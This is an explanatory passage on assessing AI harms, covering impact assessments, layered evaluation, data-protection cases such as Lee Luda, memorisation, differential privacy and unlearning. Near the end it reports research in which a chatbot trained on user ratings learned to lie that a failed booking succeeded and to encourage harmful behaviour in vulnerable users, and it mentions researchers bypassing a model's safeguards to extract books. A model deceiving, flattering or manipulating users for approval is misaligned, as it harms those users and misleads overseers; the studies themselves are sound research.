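An impact assessment can address such objections because it starts with what may happen to people. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. The best-known US document is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is now revising it. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove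 references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST is also working on a version for operators of critical infrastructure, for which it released a concept note in April 2026.

Removing a word such as "misinformation" from a framework can lead developers to overlook a hazard that still exists. A wrong court deadline is misinformation in the plain sense, but a small firm that uses the framework as its checklist may have nobody on staff who would think of this hazard without a reminder.

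NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook that accompanies its framework, recommends that organisations decide whether development or deployment should go ahead at all, and consider alternatives that do not use AI. For the charity, that could mean comparing the chatbot with adding two people to its telephone advice line. *Manage* also recommends setting aside resources for systems that update themselves, and collecting feedback during use from "potentially impacted groups" as well as users.

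The playbook is less thorough about the risks that remain after these steps. It calls for organisations to document them for "downstream acquirers" and end users, here the charity and its tenants. A firm could follow that item fully and write nothing about the court or Maria's brother.

Impact assessments also tend to stop at the effect. "Tenants may receive poor advice" is true, but it does not tell an engineer what to change. The firm would do better to use the assessment's list of affected people as the start of an STPA, and to keep FMEA for the parts with clear functions. (Data protection law requires some organisations to make a separate assessment of how they handle personal data.)

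### Three layers of evaluation

Once a developer has found a possible harm, it needs to know how likely the harm is in practice. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) argue that testing the software alone cannot show this. They propose evaluating each risk at three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its training data. The human interaction layer covers what happens to the people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Their example is misinformation, which the table applies to the tenant chatbot.

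| Layer | What evaluators want to know | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often is the output false? | Ask about 500 eviction notices and compare the answers with a lawyer's |
| Human interaction | Do people believe false output and act on it? | Show volunteers letters about invented cases, some with a wrong deadline, and count who notices |
| Systemic impact | Does the false output damage institutions that people share? | Compare court filings and waiting times in towns with and without the chatbot |

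A system can do worse at one layer and still be safer overall. Suppose one chatbot gets 2% of deadlines wrong and its users notice 10% of the errors, so 1.8% of them rely on a wrong date. A second chatbot gets 4% wrong but shows the rule next to the date, and its users notice 70% of the errors, so only 1.2% of them rely on a wrong date. A comparison based on accuracy alone would still favor the first chatbot.

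In Weidinger and colleagues' framework, evaluators can work on all the layers at the same time, and effects at one layer can feed back into another. This happens quickly in a learning system, because tenants' reactions one night help determine what the chatbot can do the next day.

Systemic effects are the hardest to evaluate before release, since some appear only when very many people use a system. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies to get a first indication of these effects. For instance, the firm could ask the court what happened when a website began to offer free template letters.

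### What developers and outsiders actually test

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of in October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, three-quarters covered text, and none covered video. Even topics with many evaluations could have gaps. Of the 83 evaluations of how systems represent or insult groups of people, 17% dealt with binary gender and occupation, and few examined religion, age or disability.

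*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a broader review, found a similar imbalance. It collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, drawn from 257 computing papers. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model and 42.6% its output, while 25.4% assessed how users and output interact (the categories overlap). Nearly half concerned fairness. Many had no threshold, so their results would not show a developer when to change the product.

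Published research shows which tests exist but not which ones companies run. To study what developers report, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them written entirely by third parties. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. They scored the reporting on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Scores ranged from 0, for no reported evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

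Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third parties' scored 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues assembled their sample. They found outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies had usually set out to evaluate it, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every topic it left out. Their comparisons of developers with their own past are more informative. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for several early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. The average across all developers was 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022, though that covered only four models. It had fallen to 0.28 for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the following quarter.

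The interviews suggest why. One participant from a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoid reporting on the environment because it has become a touchy subject. Sensitive content got the most attention, partly because offensive output embarrasses the company. Some topics, such as privacy, also lack reliable evaluation methods, so a low score does not always mean the developer was unwilling.

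Outsiders can test a model for bias without its developer's help, but they need the developer to disclose how much computing power it used and whom it paid to label data. Only 8.06% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and outsiders had published almost nothing about this labour.

Reuel and colleagues recorded whether a source reported an evaluation and how fully. They did not assess whether the evaluation was sound, and a company may run tests that it never publishes. They also left out effects that depend on a particular use, so their figures provide little evidence about human interaction or systemic impact. The results are still discouraging for small learning systems, because outside evaluators tend to choose popular models. Few would test a housing charity's chatbot, let alone retest it after each night's training.

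### Would these methods work in a software company?

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies, most of them researchers, advisers or managers, how they assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Rismani's team then explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using a surgical technique, taking about five minutes for each, and discussed each method with them for ten minutes.

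The participants liked the structure both methods offered. They found FMEA more familiar but thought it gave too little weight to the setting in which people use a system. They liked that STPA starts with people and losses, but expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Other researchers had interviewed eight people for an earlier study and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

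These are first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. They show that practitioners would welcome a more systematic method, but not that FMEA or STPA would find harms that their current methods miss. To test that, researchers would need to have several teams assess the same system, each with a different method, and compare the teams' lists with the harms that later occurred.

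The interviews are more informative about what happens after an assessment. Some companies let product teams choose whether to have an ethical review, much as New York's law leaves each employer to judge whether it needs an audit. An ethics analyst said assessors may lack the power to act on what they find. A research scientist described product teams that call a recommendation "nice" but ignore it because nobody measures their performance by it. Rismani and colleagues did not follow any product from assessment to launch, so their study doesn't show how often an assessment changed a decision. But their interviewees' accounts fit OpenAI's launch of its flattering update despite some testers' unease.

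Agreeing on a limit beforehand, like an error budget, would help here too. If the STPA produces a constraint about groundless defences, the engineers should know before the test which result would mean they don't put tonight's checkpoint on the website.

### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA takes experts a long time, so Hong and colleagues propose having a language model do much of the drafting. They tried this with GPT-4o on an app that recommends hiking trails. With the model's help, they identified 20 groups with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 distinct ones. The model could analyse all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2.

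Some of these were hazards the researchers would not have expected to find without a systematic search, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. Others, such as a lack of personalisation, were closer to missing features. Hong and colleagues worked through three hazards in detail, covering personalisation, monitoring and users' ability to withdraw consent, but not the dangerous trails. They meant only to illustrate the method, but their choice shows that developers with a list of 50 hazards still need somebody who can tell which ones might be fatal.

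The paper gives only one example and doesn't compare the model's hazards with a human expert's list, so it shows that a model can list hazards with little effort, but not that it finds the right ones. Tetteh and colleagues describe typical faults in such drafts. A model may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". To make omissions harder, their tool creates a slot for each combination of control action and error type, which the model must fill with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies.

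The tool can fill every slot and still give inconsistent results. With models from five vendors, it listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Early comparisons reported total disagreement between models only because the models had given the same controllers different names. Tetteh and colleagues then gave the tool 21 written principles, including that it should not invent facts and that constraints should be measurable. On 20 test prompts designed to provoke mistakes, its average safety score rose by 79%. This is good evidence of more careful drafting, but the score does not measure whether the hazards were real or the list was complete.

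A developer can therefore use a model to look for more possible harms, as long as people who know the setting review the results. For the tenant chatbot, a model might well list "the court becomes overloaded", but people who know the court would have to add that it has two clerks and that one of them retires in May.

### Consulting the people affected

A court clerk could quickly supply that information if asked. Many of the practitioners in the 2022 interviews wanted to involve affected communities in finding risks, but could do so only when they had the resources. One product manager explained that the people with the relevant knowledge are seldom on the team, so the company has to find them, explain the project and help them contribute. An ethicist worried about imposing "an American lens" on products for the whole world.

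Critics object that consultation is often token. A firm could settle on star ratings, then invite four tenants to a workshop, release the chatbot unchanged and say it had consulted the community. That would be worse than no consultation if it made the charity less likely to ask further questions. The tenants would also have given up an evening to make the firm look credible.

One reply is that people with no power over a decision can still improve it by supplying facts. Even without a veto, the clerk can point out that several hundred identical defences would swamp the court. This is a good reason to consult people early, while the firm is still listing losses, but it does not answer the complaint about power, because the consultation is still token if the firm hears the clerk's warning and carries on.

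It is better to give the people consulted some influence over the outcome, as van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments require. The firm could pay a panel of tenants, a landlord and a member of the court's staff, publish its reasons whenever it rejects their advice, and let the panel demand a pause in training if the court's backlog passes an agreed length. The panel would cost money and slow the firm down, and its members would disagree. Tenants may want the chatbot to suggest every possible defence, while landlords and clerks might want fewer. The panel cannot resolve that conflict, but without it the engineers would settle the matter alone when they chose the reward signal.

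No panel can include everyone affected. Maria's brother does not know that the chatbot has anything to do with him, and a tenant who will be waiting for a hearing next year cannot volunteer today. Others have to speak for them, perhaps a privacy organisation and a legal aid office, and may get their interests wrong. The firm can at least check whether the meetings make any difference. It can save its list of hazards and its reward function before the first meeting and compare them with the versions in use six months later.

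## How can people be harmed by having their data used for training?

Maria's brother could be harmed in four ways after she describes his illness to the tenant chatbot. The firm may train on the description without valid permission. The chatbot may repeat it to a stranger. It may make a false claim about him, such as that his employer sacked him for theft. And if he finds out and objects, the firm may be unable to remove what the model has learned. A remedy for one of these harms often does nothing for the others. For example, a consent form does not prevent a leak, and a developer may have had no right to use the data even if its model never leaks it.

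### Lee Luda

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, also spelled Iruda, is the best-documented case. Its developer, the start-up Scatter Lab, launched it in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*.

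Scatter Lab already ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love submitted their conversations from the messaging app KakaoTalk to get dating advice. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the company trained its chatbot on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users of the two apps, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a database, from which the chatbot picked its replies. The chatbot could therefore send someone's private sentence to a stranger even if the model had memorised nothing, and safeguards on the model's weights would not have prevented this.

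In January 2021 users of Science of Love began to complain that their conversations had leaked. Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the chatbot had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers. According to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, Scatter Lab apologised for not specifically telling users that it would train the chatbot on their conversations, but insisted that it had de-identified all the training data. The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, found that the company had not de-identified all of it.

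On 28 April 2021 the Commission imposed fines and penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. Scatter Lab had relied on a clause in its privacy policies that mentioned "new service development". The Commission held that people logging in to an app for dating advice could not tell from those words that their messages would be used to build a chatbot. The company had also collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, used information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of users who had left. It had posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences, which contained 22 first names and 34 locations.

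The sanction came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each user. A lawsuit has since put a much higher price on the harm. Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reported that about 300 people joined it at the start. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that training the chatbot was scientific research. Pseudonymised data cannot be used to identify a person without additional information. The two defences are linked because South Korean law lets organisations process such data for scientific research without consent, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains.

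The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, and Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal, so a higher court could still accept either defence.

Even the smallest award is nearly 600 times the sanction per user. But the privacy act has no class action for damages, so reports of a "class action" are misleading and only people who sue can be paid. If 300 plaintiffs each received the maximum, Scatter Lab would owe 120 million won, not much more than the regulator's sanction. Paying the minimum to all 600,000 users would cost 60 billion won. The 600,000 figure also leaves out the partners and friends in those conversations, many of whom had presumably never heard of either app.

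### Permission to train on chats

Scatter Lab used messages from one product to build another, but developers now more often train a chatbot on its own conversations with users. King and colleagues found that six leading American developers all appear to do this by default. Some keep the chats indefinitely, and four of the six appear to include children's chats. The chats may contain health information and uploaded files. Maria may be able to turn off training in her account settings, but her brother can't do the same because he has no account.

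South Korea's regulator treats this kind of reuse more leniently than it treated Lee Luda. A lawyer's column on whether such training always needs consent, 방 (2026), *개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?*, explains the position. Under guidance from 2026, a company may be able to train on users' chats without fresh consent if the training is reasonably related to the purpose for which it collected them, such as improving the replies of the same service, which is the example in the guidance. The company must consider whether people could have expected the use, whether it unfairly harms their interests, and what safeguards it has, such as a filter for account numbers and a way to opt out.

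The tenant chatbot's nightly retraining would have a fair chance of passing this test for Maria. It is harder to see how her brother could have expected it, since he does not know the conversation took place.

From 9 March 2027, a further exception will allow companies to develop AI with lawfully collected personal data for purposes unrelated to the one it was collected for. The regulator must approve each case. The company must show that anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough, that the project serves a public or social interest or protects somebody's interests, and that the risk of unfair harm is markedly low. If regulators require consent less often, the privacy of people in the training data will depend more on what the finished model can reveal about them.

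### How researchers measure memorisation

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model gives them a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output such a sequence. In the usual test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether the next 50 tokens it produces match the original exactly.

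A single attempt can easily miss a memorised passage. Suppose the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%. It then reproduces all 50 about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 90% per token, the figure falls to about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), and one attempt will almost certainly fail. But a public chatbot gets more than one attempt. If *p* is the chance of reproducing the passage in one attempt, the chance of doing so at least once in *n* independent attempts is:

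1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability *p* that a single attempt extracts a passage of training data is 0.5%, the probability that at least one of a thousand independent attempts extracts it is over 99%. Newer measures therefore estimate *p* instead of recording a single pass or fail. They may also count near-copies, since a leaked medical history is just as harmful if the model changes a comma.

Tests can also overstate memorisation. A model that has seen thousands of addresses in the form "firstname.surname@company" can correctly guess one that it has never seen. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that a badly designed test can mistake such a guess for memorisation. When researchers test properly, extracting data from a model is evidence of memorisation, but failing to extract any does not show that the model has memorised nothing.

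It also matters how common the text is. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a measure called k-eidetic memorisation. A string *s* is k-eidetic memorised if it can be extracted from the model and appears in at most *k* examples *x* in the training data *X*:

|{x ∈ X : s ⊂ x}| ≤ k

Memorization is more worrying when *k* is low. A chatbot does no harm by memorizing a court's standard form, which may appear in thousands of conversations, but it could harm a man by memorizing the dates of his hospital appointments, which may appear in only one conversation (*k* = 1).

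### What released models have given away

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* reports that earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%. That range is too wide to help a developer much, and an average doesn't show that models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data.

Famous books are an extreme case of memorisation. In tests of four commercial models from 2025, researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without bypassing any safeguards. After they bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, it produced some entire books nearly verbatim, with a score of up to 95.8%. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, in one case after 4.0%. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures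 can't be used to rank them. The tests show that long memorised passages can be extracted from a commercial product despite its safeguards. They are much weaker evidence about whether Maria's conversation could be extracted, because she told her story once, while a bestseller is copied all over the internet.

To study leaks of personal details, researchers mostly use older open models whose training data they can inspect. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested whether models would output email addresses and phone numbers from the public archive of staff emails at Enron, a bankrupt energy company. An earlier study had reported getting 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers from 5,000 prompts to a small model. To tell real leaks from inventions, the new study checked the models' output against its own list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that were certainly in the training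 data. A phone number the model invents is not a leak, but if it belongs to someone, that person may still get unwelcome calls.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) measures how strongly prompts hint at the personal data a model is being tested on. One small multilingual model reproduced 17 email addresses exactly in Italian, 12 in German and one in English. In most languages, though, the successful prompts contained strong cues, so the model could have worked out many of the addresses from the prompt. Some older reports of leaked personal data probably overstate memorisation for this reason.

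None of this tells the firm what its own chatbot has memorised. It can find out by planting invented secrets, a method that Carlini, Liu and colleagues described in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The firm adds a sentence such as "Zebedee Quill's case number is 482913" to one night's training data. It then ranks all one million possible six-digit numbers by the probability that the new checkpoint gives them. The measure is called exposure:

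exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

If the planted number ranks first among the million possibilities, exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 20 bits, and the model has memorised it. If it ranks 500,000th, exposure is 1 bit, which is typical of chance. The firm can repeat the test every night with fresh secrets, planting some of them several times to measure how much repetition affects memorisation.

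A developer's tests for memorised text apply only to the checkpoint it tested. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training can make a model reproduce memorised text from copyrighted books verbatim. A charity that retrains a published model could likewise cause it to output text that the original developer's tests did not find.

The firm can also reduce memorisation before training starts. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that models trained without duplicated passages produced memorised text about ten times less often. Removing duplicates is inexpensive and worth doing, but it can't protect a secret that appears only once in the data.

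### False statements about named people

A chatbot can also harm someone with details that were never in its training data. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his children. The story was invented but included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which would have made it more believable to a neighbour.

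Deletion can't help here because there is no record of the murder to delete. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. A language model has no entry that someone can correct, as a database does, so developers may instead block answers about the person. Blocking also suppresses true information and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

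Suing for damages is difficult too. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over a false story by ChatGPT that he had embezzled money. The only person who had seen the story, a journalist, did not believe it, and ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could be wrong. If the tenant chatbot falsely described a landlord as a convicted fraudster, and a tenant believed it and moved out, the landlord might have a better chance, but he would first have to find out what the chatbot had said.

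### A mathematical limit on what one record can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a trained model reveals. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a particular record and the other does not. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

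P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Including the record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without the record, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε and δ were both 0, the record would have no effect, and a model trained with that guarantee for every record would learn nothing from the data.

Developers usually achieve this by changing the training step. The training program calculates each record's adjustment to the weights separately and shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, which limits the influence of unusual conversations. It then adds the adjustments together and mixes in random noise before changing the weights. More noise lowers ε but usually makes the model less capable.

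Here is what ε = 2 means for Maria, ignoring δ. Suppose a debt collector thinks there is a 1% chance that the firm trained on her conversation. The odds are 1 to 99. However cleverly he studies the model, the guarantee lets those odds grow by a factor of at most e², or about 7.39:

1/99 × 7.39 ≈ 0.075, which is a probability of 0.075 / 1.075 ≈ 6.9%

So the model can raise his belief from 1% to at most about 6.9%. But the guarantee covers one record at a time, and Maria may have had five conversations, each a separate record. For five records together, ε can be as high as 5 × 2 = 10, so the factor becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,026. The odds can then rise to about 222 to 1, which limits the debt collector's belief to about 99.6%. A real attack may get nowhere near that limit, but the guarantee no longer rules out his becoming almost certain.

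### VaultGemma and the unit of protection

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 700 or 800 English words. After training, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google detected no exact or approximate memorisation, while other models in the Gemma family had reproduced some passages.

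The guarantee would allow one sequence to make some outcomes seven times as likely. It looks weaker than the test result because it is a worst-case limit covering every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented. The test used only one method on a sample of passages, and a failed extraction does not prove that the model memorized nothing. A developer needs both, since an extraction test might reveal a programming mistake that voids the guarantee and could otherwise go unnoticed.

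The protection made VaultGemma less useful. Google judged it about as useful as models trained without differential privacy some five years earlier. In a chatbot that drafts legal letters, a loss on that scale could harm tenants more than the leaks that the protection prevents. The firm might do better to use an ordinary model for the letters and keep private details out of its training data.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence, not each person. Google acknowledged that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences. If 40 tenants complain about the same landlord in 40 conversations, ε for the landlord is as high as 80, which gives him no meaningful protection. Developers can choose a larger unit, such as everything from one user's account, but this requires adding more noise. It would protect Maria across all five of her conversations, but not the landlord,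 because his details are spread across 40 other people's accounts. To protect him, the firm would need to know which records concern him, so it would have to search its data for people who never signed up.

Repeated training also weakens the guarantee. If the nightly job uses Maria's conversation on ten different nights, each with ε = 2, simply adding the losses gives a total ε of 20. More careful accounting gives a lower figure, but the firm still has to track the total. It is better to use each conversation on only one night, because later training on other people's data then reveals nothing more about it. A guarantee for the original model also doesn't cover new data. If the charity trained VaultGemma on its case notes in the ordinary way, the tenants in those notes would have no protection.

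### Taking data out again

People who want their data back face two problems, because the developer holds both the records and the model trained on them. They can lose control of the records if the developer is sold or goes bankrupt, as the chatbot company Character.AI did. According to 유 (2026), *챗봇에 털어놓은 속마음이 경매판에?* ("Are confidences to a chatbot going to auction?"), the planned sale of its 21 million accounts, more than 2.1 million of them held by teenagers, includes records of users' emotional crises. Attorneys general from 42 states have opposed the sale. Deleting conversations soon after training on them leaves a company with fewer records to sell.

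Removing data from the weights is much harder, because the only sure method is to retrain without it. Suppose Maria asks the firm in September to remove a conversation from March. The firm would have to go back to the checkpoint from the night before that conversation and repeat about 180 nights of training. Some effects of her conversation would still remain, because it helped shape answers that other tenants rated during those months, and their ratings are still in the data.

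Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed a way to retrain with less computation. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. This suits simple classifiers better than chatbots, since each model learns from only a twentieth of the data and is likely to write less well.

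Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. In a common version, the developer trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, while also training it on other text to preserve its general ability. This takes hours rather than months, but the developer can't be sure it worked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), tested several such methods and found that models treated with the ones designed to preserve general ability still held 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers stored the weights with less precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, because the unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely undid it.

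Deleting one person's data can also expose someone else. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) removed the records that were easiest to detect as training data and trained the model again. Other records that had seemed safe then became easy to detect. Removing Maria's conversation might likewise make another tenant's easier to detect, if it were then the most unusual one remaining.

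Deleting data from a learning system also conflicts with the good engineering practice of saving every checkpoint for rollback. A firm that does this has kept Maria's data in every version since March, and rolling back to one of them would restore what it had deleted. The firm should therefore set a date after which it destroys old checkpoints, and record which conversations went into each one. It cannot recall weights it has published, so it cannot later reverse the decision to train them on someone's data.

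### What European law asks of a developer

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For nightly training that would normally be the firm, though the charity may be a controller for its own advice service. European regulators advise that an assessment is usually required when processing shows two of the warning signs in their guidance. The tenant chatbot shows three of them, because it involves sensitive data, vulnerable people and new technology.

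| The assessment must contain | For the tenant chatbot |
|---|---|
| A description of the processing and its purposes | What the firm takes from each conversation, which checkpoint it goes into and when the firm deletes it |
| Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate | Whether corrected letters without names would train the model as well as whole conversations |
| The risks to the people whose data it is | Results from planted secrets, with separate entries for tenants, relatives and landlords |
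| Measures against those risks | Filters, removal of duplicates, a limit on how often each conversation is used, a route for complaints from non-users |

Where appropriate, the controller must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. If a high risk remains that it can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before it begins. It must also review the assessment at least when the risk changes. For a system that changes every night, the controller could set the triggers for a review in advance, such as a rise in exposure above 5 bits or a new category of data.

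The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers would like their models to count as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both assessments must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

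Regulators assess the claim case by case and expect documents that support it. Extraction test results would help, as would a differential privacy guarantee with a sensible privacy unit. The claim would be hard to support for the tenant chatbot, because a tenant may accidentally obtain somebody's details in an ordinary conversation, and evidence for one checkpoint does not automatically cover the next.

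If a model contains personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for the training. The Board accepts that "legitimate interests" can be that basis, without consent, if the developer has a lawful and specific interest, could not achieve the same end less intrusively, and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. People's reasonable expectations count in that balance, as they do in South Korea. If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, the regulator can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset or, in the worst case, the model. A deployer that adopts another developer's model is expected to check whether that developer broke the law in making it, so the charity should ask the firm for its assessment before signing a contract.

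In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it (Skadden, *EU Court Clarifies When Pseudonymised Data Is Not Personal Data*, 2025). It depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned. If the firm replaces tenants' names with codes and sends the conversations to a university, the conversations may be personal data for the firm, which can match the codes to the names, but not for the university. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR, as well as a provision allowing developers to rely on legitimate interests to train AI.

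The ruling did not concern AI models, and its reasoning applies poorly to free text. A conversation about a man with kidney disease, his sister and her eviction from a named street may identify him to any neighbour who reads it, even if a code replaces his name. The firm would have to consider who is likely to read the chatbot's answers, and on a housing charity's website those readers include the neighbours.

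## How can a system harm the people who use it?

The tenant chatbot can hurt Maria's brother by repeating things about him. It can also hurt Maria if she follows its advice and misses a court deadline or withholds rent she owes. People who confide in a general-purpose chatbot may come to depend on it, fall out with their families at its encouragement or sink further into a delusion. They may also thank the chatbot at the time, and the developer of a learning system may then train it on that positive feedback.

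### When users reward a harmful answer

Approval is how much a user likes an answer, and welfare is how well her life goes as a result. The two usually agree, because users can often tell whether an answer helped, as when they try a recipe. They differ when an answer causes harm only after the user has rated it, or when a false answer is more pleasant than the true one.

Suppose 100 tenants ask whether they can withhold rent because a repair is late. The law allows it for 30 of them, who each gain $200 by doing so. The other 70 lose an average of $900 each in fees and court costs if they try. The table uses invented figures to compare two answers.

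| The chatbot's answer | Average rating that evening | Effect on the 30 | Effect on the 70 | Average per tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can withhold your rent" | 4.6 stars | +$200 each | −$900 each | −$570 |
| "Only in some cases, and here is how to check yours" | 4.1 stars | +$200 each | $0 | +$60 |

Nightly training on the star ratings would favour the first answer, which leaves tenants $630 worse off on average. Letting tenants change their ratings later would help only if many did so. Of the 70 who lost money, 14 would have to cut their ratings to one star before the first answer's average fell below 4.1.

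*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own life with a chatbot. The researchers randomly set the chatbot either to take the user's side or not to. Compared with the other group, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right afterwards and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality.

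Participants were assigned to chatbots at random, so flattery very probably caused these differences. Whether it did lasting harm is less clear. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check who apologised. They had also asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. People's intentions can also differ from what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed people's choices when something real was at stake.

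### Learning whom to manipulate

An early experiment suggests that training on approval can produce something worse than general flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) began with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other models played the users and gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected fresh conversations with the new version and repeated the process.

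Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs or violence, and it learned to encourage them.

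In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a set of users in which only 2% would reward bad behaviour. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, because other cues distinguished the two groups.

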